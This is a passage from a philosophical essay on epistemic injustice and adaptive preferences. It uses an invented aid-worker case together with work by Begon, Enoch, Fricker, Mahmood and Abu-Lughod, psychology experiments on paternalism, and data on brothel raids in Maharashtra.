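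Perrine argues that even this need not be insulting, and borrows an example from the philosopher Edward Craig. A man always thinks it is one day earlier in the week than it is, so anyone can work out the day by asking him and adding one. They can still respect him for the many other things he knows. But they know about his error because they have compared his answers with a calendar, and the aid worker has nothing comparable for the trader. Without some independent record of when people like her are wrong, an aid worker who reads her words as a symptom is only guessing.

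Theories of adaptive preference can make an outsider's guess about why someone has a preference look better founded than it is. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what really explains her preference. If he is right, she can't report that explanation, and a sincere denial from her is what we would expect when the guess is correct.

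Jessica Begon adopts this account in *Disability, rationality, and justice*. She argues that someone who discovered the hidden cause of their preference would either give it up or find independent reasons for it. If they have independent reasons, the preference is no longer adaptive in this sense. The trader has already given two such reasons. But Begon also imagines a disabled person who learns in therapy that one of their preferences stems from stigma, pushes the thought away and insists, "I didn't want to go to university anyway". She counts this preference as still adaptive because the person is deceiving themselves. An outsider may not be able to tell a good reason from a self-deceiving one, and a prejudiced listener will readily hear self-deception. The agency can at least check the trader's reasons.

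A diagnosis that people's accounts are unreliable can also produce the evidence that supports it. If traders learn that their reasons change nothing, some will stop giving them, and others will say whatever ends the interview fastest. Their answers will then be poor evidence of what serves them, just as the aid worker assumed. The agency would have caused this by not listening, but the traders would look passive or inconsistent in its records.

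### Psychiatric diagnosis

Russo (2023), who has personal experience of psychiatric treatment, objects in *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency* to how clinical academics have used Fricker's work. They usually blame the stigma of mental illness for the disbelief patients meet, and recommend more listening and empathy. Russo argues that diagnosis is a main cause of the disbelief. In Russo's account, a psychiatric diagnosis rests on no replicable medical test, yet it can change a person's legal position. Not every diagnosis permits forced treatment, but nobody can force treatment on a person without one. Russo quotes Kerstin Kempker, who survived three years of forced detention and insulin shocks. Kempker says her diagnosis turned what would otherwise have been deprivation of liberty and bodily injury into medical treatment.

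Russo also draws on a legal analysis in which Beaupert argues that mental health laws depend on portraying people as lacking capacity and "insight" (roughly, recognising that one is ill). If staff treat a patient's disagreement with the diagnosis as a lack of insight and her agreement as a sign of recovery, they make the aid worker's mistake of applying different assumptions to different answers. Some people who deny that they are ill are ill, but their denial can't prove it, because people who are well would say the same.

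The consequences differ greatly by race. Russo cites figures from England, where the rate of detention under the Mental Health Act is nearly five times as high for Black people as for white people. Black people there also receive community treatment orders, which impose conditions on patients living outside hospital, more than ten times as often. In the United States, African Americans are diagnosed with psychosis three to four times as often as Euro-Americans. Russo concludes that diagnosis systematically subjects whole groups of people to testimonial injustice.

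The figures show who is more likely to be detained, but they don't fully support that claim. They don't show how many of the diagnoses were wrong, or how much of the gap is due to clinicians' prejudice rather than to poverty or to how late, and by what route, people reach services. Russo's argument about the law is stronger because it doesn't depend on the diagnoses being wrong. If the law lets others overrule a category of people, they can still overrule a patient in that category even when a kind clinician listens attentively. Russo therefore wants to change the laws as well as how clinicians behave, and points to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Russo reads as prohibiting detention and forced treatment based on a psychiatric diagnosis.

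An aid agency's file has no such legal power, but a label in it can last just as long. Suppose the trader applies to the agency for a small loan a year later and says she can manage the repayments. A colleague with no prejudice against poor women reads "conditioned to refuse", takes it for a professional finding and gives her word a little less weight. It is hard to accuse this colleague of testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, since the record seems reliable. The trader is still worse off because of a prejudice, which only had to influence the original entry. After that, people could pass on its effect in good faith, and a machine that used the file could pass it on too.

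### Can a correct diagnosis be respectful?

Defenders of the concept know about these dangers. Their best argument is that giving it up would also be dangerous, because mistreatment that nobody complains about might go unremedied. Begon maintains that a correct diagnosis "need not constitute epistemic injustice", and supports this by asking what a preference is supposed to be evidence of.

A preference can be a poor guide to the person's well-being, to what justice owes her, or to both. Begon calls it a well-being adaptive preference when a covert influence has produced it, so that the person acts on reasons she wouldn't accept if she knew them. Begon thinks nearly everyone has some of these. Most are no business of the state's, such as a deaf person's preference for a life without music, if it formed in this way. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what a person is entitled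 to, and it may be perfectly rational. Begon describes three rational kinds:

- Someone whom employers keep turning away because of a disability deliberately comes to care less about work and more about friends and hobbies.
- A disabled student stays away from universities that exclude people like her, but would gladly attend an accessible one.
- A girl gives up science because of a sexist teacher and, on learning this as an adult, says that he was right because science isn't for women.

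In the first two cases, an official can believe everything the person says about her reasons and still refuse to conclude that she has been treated justly. Even the woman who gave up science may be a good judge of what would serve her now, given her other beliefs. But none of these preferences shows that work, university or science is unimportant, or that the person gave it up freely.

This removes much of the conflict in the trader's case. Like the student, she has made a sensible choice from poor options. Begon says that in such cases the state should supply the missing alternatives, decide with the people affected what those should be, and not interfere with the choice itself. The agency could believe her, leave her alone and start an evening course. Begon reserves consciousness-raising for cases where adaptation has distorted people's values, and even then wants it to come with real options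 and discussion. In the case of Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, the kiln should train women as moulders. That would be enough if Baber's reading is correct, but if Nussbaum's is, someone may also need to persuade Jayamma that skilled work is for people like her.

But Begon's claim is about correct diagnoses, and an outsider has to make the diagnosis before anyone knows whether it is correct. To distinguish the student from the woman who gave up science, an official has to know what each would want under better conditions. The obvious way to find out is to ask them and believe their answers. Begon admits that sometimes an official has only the choice to go on. An official who doesn't ask, or doesn't believe the answer, may well mistake a sensible choice for one that reflects a distorted value.

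Even a correct diagnosis can be unjust. If Tom Ripley had been innocent, Greenleaf would have been right that Marge's suspicion was false, but he would still have treated her unfairly if he dismissed good evidence because she was a woman. Similarly, a prejudiced aid worker may have correctly written that the trader had lowered her hopes, but without any good evidence. Begon's "need not" allows for such cases.

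Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to build respect into the definition. Her test of autonomy concerns the options a person has, not which of them she prefers, so it doesn't condemn any way of life as such. As Begon explains it, a person should be able to reflect on her preference while considering valuable alternatives that she can imagine herself taking. Terlazzo also distinguishes global from local autonomy. A person can have the general capacity to run her own life but fail to exercise it on a particular matter. Calling the trader's preference about training adaptive therefore doesn't imply that she is incompetent, and the aid worker should still trust her about prices, customers and her children.

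That protects against sweeping disbelief, and it would have stopped the colleague from using an old note about a course to judge her ability to repay a loan. It protects her less on the matter in question, because prejudice, too, is often limited to particular subjects. Perrine imagines a car owner who considers his mechanic an expert on engines but, out of prejudice against people who left education after high school, discounts whatever the mechanic says about the stock market. Crawford points out that the same stereotype can raise a woman's credibility about people's feelings and lower it on questions that call for cool reasoning. An aid worker could respect the trader's knowledge of the market and still assume that women like her can't judge what is good for them.

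Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, defends a harsher conclusion, which Enoch calls dangerous. Consent matters, on this view, because it is good for people to write their own life stories. That involves both sovereignty, or having the last word, and nonalienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch argues that a preference isn't properly a person's own in the second sense if injustice towards her has shaped it in the appropriate way. In the main example, a woman in a highly conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. When she again chooses to eat less, she has the last word, but Enoch denies that she is writing her own life story. This weakens, and may remove, one important reason for not interfering with her choice.

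Enoch limits this conclusion in several ways. It is never in itself a reason to interfere, and it comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. Interventions are expensive and often fail, and overruling the woman would still violate her sovereignty. Most importantly for the trader, the conclusion doesn't apply to people who pick the best of several bad options. Enoch says that taking that option away without improving the others would be "adding insult to injury". Enoch therefore asks which alternatives a person is comparing when they prefer something. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a woman in a nineteenth-century Mormon community agrees to become a man's third wife. If she prefers this to staying single in that community, her choice may be rational. Her preference begins to look adaptive only if she would prefer the marriage even to life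 in a more equal society. Choosing the marriage also doesn't mean that she consents to having had such poor options.

Enoch could believe everything the hungry woman says about what she wants and why, and deny only that her wanting it carries its usual moral weight. So in principle, the argument involves no credibility deficit.

If a woman says she stands wholeheartedly by a choice shaped by oppression, Enoch thinks this may only show how deep the oppression goes. Yet Enoch also allows that people can make such a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps once they understand where it came from, but leaves open exactly what this takes. Until someone settles that, an outsider can take her endorsement as proof either that the preference is hers or that it isn't.

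Because Enoch's argument depends on injustice, it also gives the people who have been wronged most the weakest claim to noninterference on grounds of nonalienation. Enoch would say that the injustice has weakened their claim and the theory only describes this. That is a fair defense of the theory, but an official rarely knows what caused a stranger's preference. It is much easier to see that the stranger is poor, infer that she has suffered injustice and discount her choice. The official then judges her by her social group when he or she should have relied on evidence about her life, and can believe that this serves justice.

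### In the case file

All three defenders give similar replies to the charge that the diagnosis is insulting. They say that the fault lies in the circumstances, not the person, and that people can be unfree in one matter without being defective in general. Begon concedes in a note that people may still experience the diagnosis as an insult. Enoch adds that philosophers are looking for true answers, not proclaiming anything about anybody, and that if announcing those answers would do harm, that is a good reason not to announce them widely. But an aid worker who writes "conditioned to refuse" announces the diagnosis to everyone who opens the file, without the defenders' qualifications. The entry doesn't record whether the trader's preference is a poor guide to her well-being or only to what she is owed, whether the failure is limited to this one matter, or which better options she was comparing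 the course with.

Enoch recommends modesty about these judgements, partly because it is so hard to distinguish a preference shaped by injustice from a sensible choice among bad options, and partly because finding out might require unacceptable intrusion. But Enoch also notes that erring on the side of noninterference is not always safer, as with the woman who goes hungry. A health worker can establish that she is malnourished without interpreting her words, and offering her more food doesn't override her preferences, since she can refuse it.

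The trader's case calls for even less. The aid worker could ask whether she would come if the classes ran in the evening and led to work. If she says yes, her refusal was about the timetable and the job prospects, and the label is wrong. If she says no, something else is keeping her away, and the aid worker can ask what it is. She may be too tired in the evenings, have no one to mind the children, or doubt the promise of work. An aid worker who writes the same three words again without asking has decided in advance what a second refusal means.

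## Who lacks the right concepts, the speaker or the outsider?

An outsider can accept that a speaker is honest and sensible and still think the speaker has no words for part of her situation. A speaker who has suffered hermeneutical injustice may understate a wrong because she has never learned to think of it as one. But unequal power can also leave the outsider without the right concepts. In that case, the speaker's account is accurate, and the outsider either can't follow it or doesn't try.

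### Clean water in Andhra Pradesh

The malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh seem to have lacked a concept. In a passage that Baber quotes, Nussbaum writes that before the government's consciousness-raising programme the women "apparently had no feeling of anger or protest about their physical situation". She concludes that the programme challenged "entrenched preferences and satisfactions" by introducing a standard of good human functioning.

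Baber thinks the women had preferred clean water all along, and says the programme only told them what was available. Baber doubts they would ever have told anyone, "We don't like clean water, we enjoy our malnutrition."

Baber's reply is convincing about what the women preferred. But a woman can prefer clean water all her life without having the concept of malnutrition, or the idea that the authorities owe her a better supply. The programme may have taught the women that clean water was available, that their diet was making them ill, and that they had a claim on the local government. Baber's reply covers only the first. Elsewhere in the article, Baber allows for "normative ignorance", in which people follow one moral code because they know of no other. Someone in that position lacks more than information about her options, even if nothing is wrong with her desires. So Baber's argument counts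 against the claim that deprivation had deformed what the women wanted, but not against the claim that they lacked a concept.

The village women's lack of anger doesn't settle the matter either. In *Do We Still Need Experts?*, Brancazio and Levy mention evidence from Nussbaum that marginalised people sometimes underreport pain. They say it is unclear whether these people lack the concepts or have learned that nobody will believe them. The village women, like Jayamma at her kiln, may have had complaints they didn't make to visitors. The best evidence would be how they talked about the water among themselves before the programme arrived. Baber can only guess at that, and Nussbaum seems to have relied on what the women said afterwards.

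Several philosophers think that people rarely lack concepts for their own hardships. As Brancazio and Levy report, Kristie Dotson objects that Fricker treats a culture as if it had a single set of concepts, when subordinated groups are likely to develop their own. Medina (2012) similarly argues in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* that nobody can properly assess a silence without looking at a society's different communities of interpretation. To explain the exceptions, Charles Mills suggests that white Americans excluded Black people so openly that Black communities could compare experiences and work out a shared view of white power, whereas white women were more isolated from one another and had divided loyalties.

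If Mills is right, an outsider should suspect a missing concept mainly when a speaker has had nobody to discuss the shared experience with. The women in Andhra Pradesh lived in the same village and had the same bad water, so they probably had plenty to say to each other about it. But discussing malnutrition doesn't help much when everyone you know is malnourished.

### Concepts that outsiders ignore

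Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, agrees that many victims of hermeneutical injustice understand themselves perfectly well. She arranges the cases by how widely others can understand the speaker. She still puts Carmita Wood at one extreme, because in Fricker's view Wood could not fully make sense of the harassment even to herself. The other extreme is Joe, whom a religious fanatic stalks in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Almost anybody would understand Joe, who is educated, white and middle-class, but the police have no box on their form for what is happening to him.

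Between these extremes are groups with well-developed concepts that outsiders don't share. Fricker's example is Caribbean immigration to Britain after the Second World War. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers. Mike and Trevor Phillips, who grew up as children of these immigrants, recall that they never interpreted hostility as "rejection", because they never believed that Britain had a choice. They were citizens, and what mattered was whether the country treated them as such. A well-meaning researcher who asked whether they felt accepted would have asked the wrong question, and might have taken their puzzled answers as a sign of confusion.

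A hearer may blamelessly fail to understand such a group. Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes a more culpable failure, "willful hermeneutical ignorance". It arises because people's social position affects what they notice and need to understand, and because they depend on each other for language and concepts. People with little power soon notice when the common concepts don't fit their lives, and together they develop better ones. People with more power can usually get by without learning these. In Pohlhaus's definition, they "continue to misunderstand and misinterpret the world" although better concepts are available.

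Pohlhaus develops this idea through the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, arguing that Fricker's analysis of the case is too limited. Robinson testifies that he helped his accuser, Mayella Ewell, because he felt sorry for her, and the prosecutor treats this as an outrage. Pity is a familiar concept, and Robinson's own neighbours would have understood him at once. But a juror who accepted that a Black man could pity a white woman would have had to give up his belief that white people ranked above Black people.

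Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. The speaker has adequate concepts, but the hearer wilfully keeps using prejudiced ones, so the speaker can't add what she knows to the community's knowledge. Donnelly, in *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, accuses white feminist academics of this in their treatment of work by women of colour. If the accusation is right, even people committed to women's liberation can do this.

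Fricker would distinguish some of these cases from hermeneutical injustice, which in her view requires a gap in shared concepts and need not be anyone's fault. When people have a concept but don't apply it because the truth would be uncomfortable, she sees a fault in how they handle evidence. The two problems overlap when a dominant group has kept a concept out of general use out of self-interest.

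By this standard, the aid worker who wrote "conditioned to refuse" about the market trader had no conceptual gap, since he or she surely knows what it means to lose a morning's pay. Brancazio and Levy cite an idea of Arianna Falbo's that fits the case better. Falbo points out that people can go wrong because they have too many distorting concepts, as when they think of a man as a "golden boy" and so never apply the word "rapist" to him, though they know it well. Similarly, an aid worker fresh from a training day on adaptive preferences may explain a refusal by conditioning before considering the timetable.

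### Pious women and liberal terms

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women whose aims are harder for a liberal outsider to describe. *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (Mahmood, 2006) draws on fieldwork from 1995 to 1997 in five Cairo mosques where women taught each other scripture and pious conduct. The movement brought women into a field of learning that had belonged to men, but it upheld a tradition that gives women a subordinate place and prizes virtues such as shyness.

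One of the women, Amal, was outspoken and self-confident, and had once thought it would be hypocritical to act shy when she didn't feel it. After reading a verse of the Quran about a woman who walks shyly towards Moses, she decided that she had to create shyness by acting shy until it became part of her. Her friend Nama compared this with wearing the veil. At first it is embarrassing, and people say you will look older and never find a husband, but "with time, your inside learns to feel shy without the veil".

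Amal is describing how she trained herself to want what a male-dominated tradition asks of women, so an aid worker looking for adaptive preferences might take her account as proof that she has them. But she chose the training and can explain how it works, which makes her more like Elster's Stoic than his fox. She also wasn't simply going along with her family. None of the four women in her circle came from a devout home, and some had to struggle against relatives to become devout.

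Mahmood also criticises more sympathetic outsiders. Many feminist scholars, uncomfortable with calling such women deluded, have instead looked for hidden resistance in what they do. This credits the women with agency, the capacity to act for themselves, only when they can be read as opposing male authority. Mahmood argues that people also exercise agency when they work to live up to a norm. A scholar who praises Amal as a secret rebel overrides her account, just as one who pities her does.

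Mahmood's evidence shows that an outsider can badly misdescribe what women like Amal are doing. It doesn't show that shyness is good for them, and Mahmood doesn't try to show that. These women had jobs, religious learning and a group to discuss it with, so their fluency is a poor guide to whether hungry women in a remote village have concepts for everything that harms them.

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod (2002) raised a similar objection in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and officials presented the war partly as a rescue of Afghan women. She opposes forcing women to wear the burqa, as the Taliban did, but argues that outsiders who denounce it as a medieval imposition may violate the women's own understanding of what they are doing. Before the Taliban, the burqa was one of many regional ways of showing respectability. An Afghan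 street vendor in Pakistan, who wore a large scarf, told a reporter that other refugees would tease her if she wore a burqa, because it was for "good women" who stayed at home. She saw it as a mark of higher status than her own. An outsider who asked only whether women were free or forced would have missed this. Abu-Lughod admits that she is no expert on Afghanistan, and her view of what most Afghan women would wear if they could choose is partly a guess.

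She also quotes the proceedings of a conference that Christian women missionaries held in Cairo in 1906. The introduction says of Muslim women, "They will never cry for themselves", because centuries of oppression weigh them down. This is very close to claiming that the oppressed lack the concepts to see their oppression. It gave the missionaries licence to speak for Muslim women, and no Muslim woman could have refuted it by saying that she was content.

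People in the West did listen to some Afghan women. The Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan (RAWA) had campaigned since 1977 for a secular democracy, and its reports of Taliban abuses reached a wide American audience. RAWA also opposed the American bombing from the beginning, but according to Abu-Lughod, people heard only its messages about the Taliban. RAWA's members were radical feminists, so nobody could have said that their views on the war were ignored because they lacked the concept of women's rights.

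Zaynab, a villager in southern Egypt, also had the concept and applied it where the outsider didn't expect. In *Do Muslim Women Need Saving?*, Abu-Lughod (2013) recounts telling Zaynab about her new book on the Western belief that Muslim women are oppressed. Zaynab objected that many women *are* oppressed and don't get their rights in work or schooling. When Abu-Lughod asked whether Islam was the reason, Zaynab was shocked and said, "It's the government." Security officers regularly ate at her son's café without paying the full price, and they had just had his waiter arrested after another customer got breakfast first.

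*Do Muslim Women Need Saving? by Lila Abu-Lughod*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes the book on a "profound incommensurability" between village women's lives and the terms used to imagine them in the field of rights. Zaynab's complaint suggests that the gap is narrower, at least in her case. She used the word "rights" without difficulty and disagreed about who was violating them. She could still be wrong about the causes. The police were clearly exploiting her family, but that doesn't rule out other reasons why many girls of her generation, including Zaynab, never went to school.

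Some readers take this work as a reason to give up judging other people's preferences by any general standard. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, notes that neither anthropologist writes directly about adaptive preferences, but reads them as equating universal standards with imperialism. That would undermine the concept of adaptive preferences, so Lemay defends a "weak universalism" meant to keep the concept and avoid the imperialism. Abu-Lughod's position leaves room for such a view, since she rejects the idea that outsiders should never judge and thinks having enough to eat should be a universal human right. That standard covers the women in Andhra Pradesh but doesn't count against Amal.

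### The experts' dilemma

The outsider can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet. Aragon (2019), in *Global Gender Justice and Epistemic Oppression*, describes the choice facing Western feminists. If they speak for women in poorer countries, they may distort those women's experience and silence them further. But if they refuse, they abandon a responsibility to oppose injustice. Aragon recommends that they examine their own part in silencing people. That is good advice, but a health worker who has just met a malnourished woman still has to decide what to say to her.

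Brancazio and Levy imagine an expert who doubts neither the speaker's sincerity nor her ability, but thinks she lacks a concept that would make her account more accurate. Accepting her account may leave her real problem untreated, but correcting it may be a testimonial injustice. This dilemma arises only if her social position has kept the concept from her and its absence harms her. A patient who says she has broken her arm lacks only a technical term, so she suffers no injustice when the doctor calls it a distal radius fracture.

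Brancazio and Levy's main example is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. Many people say that a diagnosis finally made sense of their lives, including some who had first rejected it. Brancazio and Levy find this unsurprising, because ADHD consists of patterns over long periods, and other people are often better than we are at seeing patterns in our behaviour. People who still think their diagnosis was wrong are less likely to publish such accounts, so the reports are less decisive than they look. But they show that a person can come to prefer an expert's concept to her own earlier understanding.

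Two medical cases in which doctors attributed a physical complaint to anxiety show how similar a good correction and a bad one can look. Someone having a first panic attack may insist that it is a heart attack, and a doctor who says otherwise may be right. In the other case, doctors gave a woman anxiety medication for stomach pain at night. It didn't help, and she felt that they then lost interest in her pain. Brancazio and Levy add that a doctor might correctly diagnose panic and still disbelieve the patient out of prejudice, and so commit one injustice while relieving another.

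On Fricker's definition, an unprejudiced expert who corrects someone for good reasons commits no testimonial injustice, so the dilemma is about the risk that the outsider is prejudiced. That risk is hard for outsiders to judge in themselves, because the belief that a speaker lacks concepts is just what prejudice against her group would produce, and it feels more generous than thinking her a liar or a fool. A heart examination can help settle whether a patient is panicking, but no comparable test can settle whether a woman lacks the concept of a right.

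### Telling the difference

A speaker who starts using an outsider's concept may have gained something she lacked, may already have had an equivalent, or may be repeating the outsider's words because doing so benefits her. We would expect different things under each explanation.

| What to look for | She lacked the concept | She already had it | She is repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her talk before the outsider came | No equivalent, even among friends | Her own word or a familiar complaint | Could be either |
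| Her first response | Puzzlement or resistance, then new thoughts about old events | "Of course", or a correction | Quick agreement |
| A year after the outsider leaves | She applies it to new matters | She may go back to her own word | She drops it |
| Criticism of the outsider | She becomes able to make it | She can make it from the start | She avoids it |

The adoption has to be free to count for much, and a lending agency is badly placed to judge whether it is, because a woman who notices that the word "empowerment" pleases the loan officer has a good reason to use it. Brancazio and Levy think an expert's correction is most likely to be sound when the expert shares the speaker's social position but has had opportunities the speaker hasn't. Carmita Wood's discussion group was in roughly this position, and none of the women who recognised her experience had the power to grant or refuse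 her claim.

If the speaker keeps using the concept after the outsider has gone, that is better evidence that they aren't just being polite. It shows that the idea has become part of how they think, but not that it is true. The girl in Begon's example kept her sexist teacher's view of science into adulthood, long after he had any authority over her.

A speaker who uses the concept to criticise the person who taught it gives stronger evidence that she has made it her own, because the teacher had no reason to coach her to do that. The women in Andhra Pradesh come close to passing this test, since a government ran the programme and a government then had to face their demands. The immigrants' children in Britain did something similar when they demanded that the country honour the citizenship it had proclaimed. But a speaker who never criticises the outsider hasn't failed the test, since she may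 have no complaint or may be afraid of losing help. The test also can't show whether the women in Andhra Pradesh learned the concept from the programme or already had it. To find out, someone would have had to ask them open questions before the programme began and write down the answers in the women's own words.

Outsiders should test their own concepts too. O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, argues that some concepts are objectively better than others because they group similar things together, which supports more reliable generalisations. Seeing one bluebird lay a blue egg is a fair reason to expect blue eggs from other bluebirds, but not from every bird in the garden. O'Madagain concludes that people often have a duty to adopt a better-informed person's concept in their own later thinking, as well as using it to understand what that person said. Either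 side can have this duty. The village women had reason to adopt "malnourished" from a health worker because it groups people whom better food will help. "Conditioned to refuse" does badly by this standard because it groups a trader who would happily come to an evening class with one who would turn down anything. The agency can predict very little from it about what either will do next.

It also fails Brancazio and Levy's condition that any correction must aim to reduce harm to the speaker, not just make her easier for the listener to understand. They add that even a justified correction should rarely replace her own understanding. The aid worker could meet both conditions by telling the trader about the idea of lowered expectations and asking whether it fits. The trader might say that it does, and remember something she once wanted. Or she might answer that the agency has low expectations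 for her, because it thinks a course that left two of her neighbours without work is good enough.

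## Do aid workers, researchers and officials discount what deprived people say?

The market trader, her aid workers and the probabilities attached to them are invented. Real outsiders may underestimate a poor person's judgement before she says anything, or they may hear her account and give it too little weight. Most of the experiments test for the first error, because participants never hear from the people they judge. Field reports describe officials overriding people who did speak, but the reports seldom include a comparison group.

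### Cash or food

*Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on how people choose to help. The paper calls help paternalistic when it restricts the recipient's choices, as a food parcel does compared with cash. In the first experiment, 100 Americans read about GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people in Kenya and Uganda, and then rated statements such as "Poor people don't always know what is good for them". The prejudiced aid worker believes almost exactly this about the trader.

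On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the mental capacity of the Kenyans and Ugandans at −0.39 on average and their own at 0.31. They also expected that they would spend the money more wisely than the recipients would. Participants who thought better of the recipients tended to give more of a 25-cent bonus to GiveDirectly (a correlation of 0.27). This doesn't show that opinions of the poor drove the donations, because someone who already disliked cash aid might have justified that by thinking less of the people receiving it.

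The second experiment dealt with this problem by giving all 202 participants the same facts about "Nia", a real country under a false name, but in different wording. Some read that 14 per cent of Nians were illiterate and others that 86 per cent were literate, and other statistics were reworded in the same way. The average rating of Nians' mental capacity was −0.74 with the negative wording and 1.25 with the positive wording. Donations changed much less. Participants gave the Red Cross, which mostly provides goods and services, about one cent more than GiveDirectly with the negative wording and about two cents less with the positive wording. The wording accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in donations.

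In a third experiment, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted on which of two charities should get $1,000. Cash won 46.3 per cent of the votes among visitors who heard that the recipients were often "smart and ambitious" people who wanted to build businesses, and 37.5 per cent among those who heard that they were often "illiterate and resigned" and might live in dirty huts. One visitor explained their vote by writing that "most poor people don't know what to do with the money". However, the second description also mentioned starvation, and it is reasonable to send food to starving people regardless of their intelligence. Schroeder and colleagues found little sign of this reasoning in the visitors' explanations, but few visitors mentioned needs at all.

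No Kenyan or Ugandan told the participants what he or she wanted, so the participants had no testimony to discount. In terms of the earlier example, the experiments show how an outsider might start at 0.1 when 0.3 would be fairer, but not what happens when the trader explains herself.

Participants also doubted people who weren't poor. In another experiment, 98 Americans chose which of two policies would be more effective for each of five goals, for instance a ban on the unhealthiest fast food or a rule that restaurants must print calorie counts. On average, they picked the restrictive policy 2.58 times for "an average citizen" and 1.58 times for themselves. University of Chicago students chose between policies in seven pairs of school policies and picked, on average, 3.28 restrictive policies for themselves, 3.57 for students at DePaul University, across town, and 5.09 for middle-school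 children.

It's less clear why people prefer to restrict others. In both of these experiments, participants rated other people's mental capacity below their own, but the ratings didn't significantly explain the preference. In two similar experiments, the ratings explained at least part of it. The newer paper *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* reports a comparable gap in contracts that help people stick to their goals. An aid worker who wants to steer the trader's choices may therefore want to steer a colleague's too, although the colleague is much better placed to refuse.

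The last of the nine experiments tested the reverse effect and found that participants thought people who received restrictive help were less mentally capable than people who received freer help. If this happens outside the laboratory, an agency that hands out food parcels makes its clients look less competent to officials who meet them later.

### Joe's television

Serena Hagerty and Kate Barasz of Harvard Business School studied how people judge what poorer people need. Their 2020 paper covers 11 studies with more than 4,000 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. In the early studies, participants read that Joe had won a $200 gift card and spent it on a flat-screen television, and they rated how permissible his purchase was. Some read that Joe had a low-paying job and others that he had a high-paying one. Across the studies, people found the same purchases less acceptable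 for someone on a low income because they thought that person needed less.

These participants thought that fewer things were necessary for a poor man. This can't be defended on the grounds that $200 matters more to him, perhaps because he has an unpaid bill, since that suggests he has more urgent needs. The participants also preferred to give poorer people strict necessities, even when these were worth less and the alternative would have been more valuable to the recipient.

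The double standard also appeared in four later online studies of showy purchases, with 1,005 American adults in total. Participants still generally found such purchases permissible for poorer people, with or without a justification. In research on environmentally harmful purchases, however, participants judged people on low incomes less harshly than richer people for the same purchase, apparently because they assumed that the environment was a luxury concern for the poor. This is kinder than disapproving of Joe's television, but participants were still deciding what poor people care about without asking them.

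These judgements concern the claim "this is good for me", and outsiders sometimes know better than the speaker whether that is true. An official who thinks like the participants might hear the trader say she needs a smartphone and write down that she wants one. Joe never explains why he bought the television, so the study doesn't show whether a good explanation would have helped him.

### Removing the impatient option

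In an experiment in Cologne, the people whom others judged did get to say something about themselves. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people to decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered:

- €15 in six months
- €2 today and €12 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The deciders gained nothing from removing an option and could send advice instead. They still removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for the most patient one. About 45 per cent consistently imposed a minimum level of patience on others, while 38 per cent never removed anything. The deciders generally believed that their restrictions helped.

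Ambuehl and colleagues found that patient deciders restricted other people's choices more than impatient ones did. This fits the explanation that people treat their own ideals as right for everyone. If they were instead trying to save others from temptations that they give in to themselves, the impatient deciders should have been the strictest. Deciders also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own, so the patient ones underestimated how often their restrictions would stop someone from choosing what they wanted.

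In one part of the experiment, the deciders saw how the other person had described themselves. They imposed substantially more patience on people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who said they were impatient and content. These self-descriptions therefore influenced the deciders, but many still wouldn't allow the most impatient choices.

The deciders overrode participants' preferences but didn't necessarily disbelieve them. A decider can accept that someone is happy being impatient and still think they ought to be more patient. Identity prejudice is also hard to blame, because the deciders were restricting unknown laboratory participants, not members of a group they might look down on. The experiment suggests that ordinary, well-meaning people will override a stranger simply because they would have chosen differently. The same habit could do more harm to poor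 people, because taking €4 today may look foolish to a decider whose rent is paid when the person choosing it owes rent and needs the money now.

### A woman who stays

Outsiders don't always take a puzzling choice as evidence of impaired judgment. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey by Chakrabarty and colleagues, asked lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought her attitudes had adapted to her situation, but tended to see them as rational, free and true to who she was. Their answers are closer to Baber's view that Vasanti stayed because she feared homelessness more than beatings than to the description "conditioned to refuse". The story's cultural setting did not affect the answers, but respondents' gender and politics did.

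Some respondents also tended to blame the woman. People who think she made a free and rational choice may find it easier to hold her responsible for what follows, so believing a deprived person doesn't guarantee treating her well. The survey also made it easy to believe her, because the written story stated as fact what a real listener would have to take on her word, and the respondents had no shelter place to offer or refuse. An official might be more suspicious than they were, or might have become less suspicious through experience.

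### The raids in Maharashtra

Police in India have raided brothels to rescue victims of trafficking. Under the Immoral Traffic (Prevention) Act of 1956, they can search a suspected brothel without a warrant and remove anyone they find there, regardless of age or consent. A magistrate can hand an adult woman over to her husband or parents, or detain her in a protective home for one to three years for her "care and protection".

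*Raided* (Pai, Murthy and Seshu, 2018) followed up 243 women whom police had picked up in Maharashtra between 2005 and 2017. The project was a partnership between a local non-profit (SANGRAM), a sex workers' collective with more than 5,000 members (VAMP) and a Dutch human rights group. Sex workers trained by the project did much of the research. They visited homes and shelters, made phone calls and filed requests for official information.

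| What the researchers recorded | Women |
|---|---|
| Under 18 at the time of the raid | 2 of 243 |
| Said they were in sex work voluntarily and had not wanted rescue | 193 of 243 (79%) |
| Had been trafficked, but were now in sex work and wanted to stay | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Went back to sex work after release | 168 of 218 (77%) |

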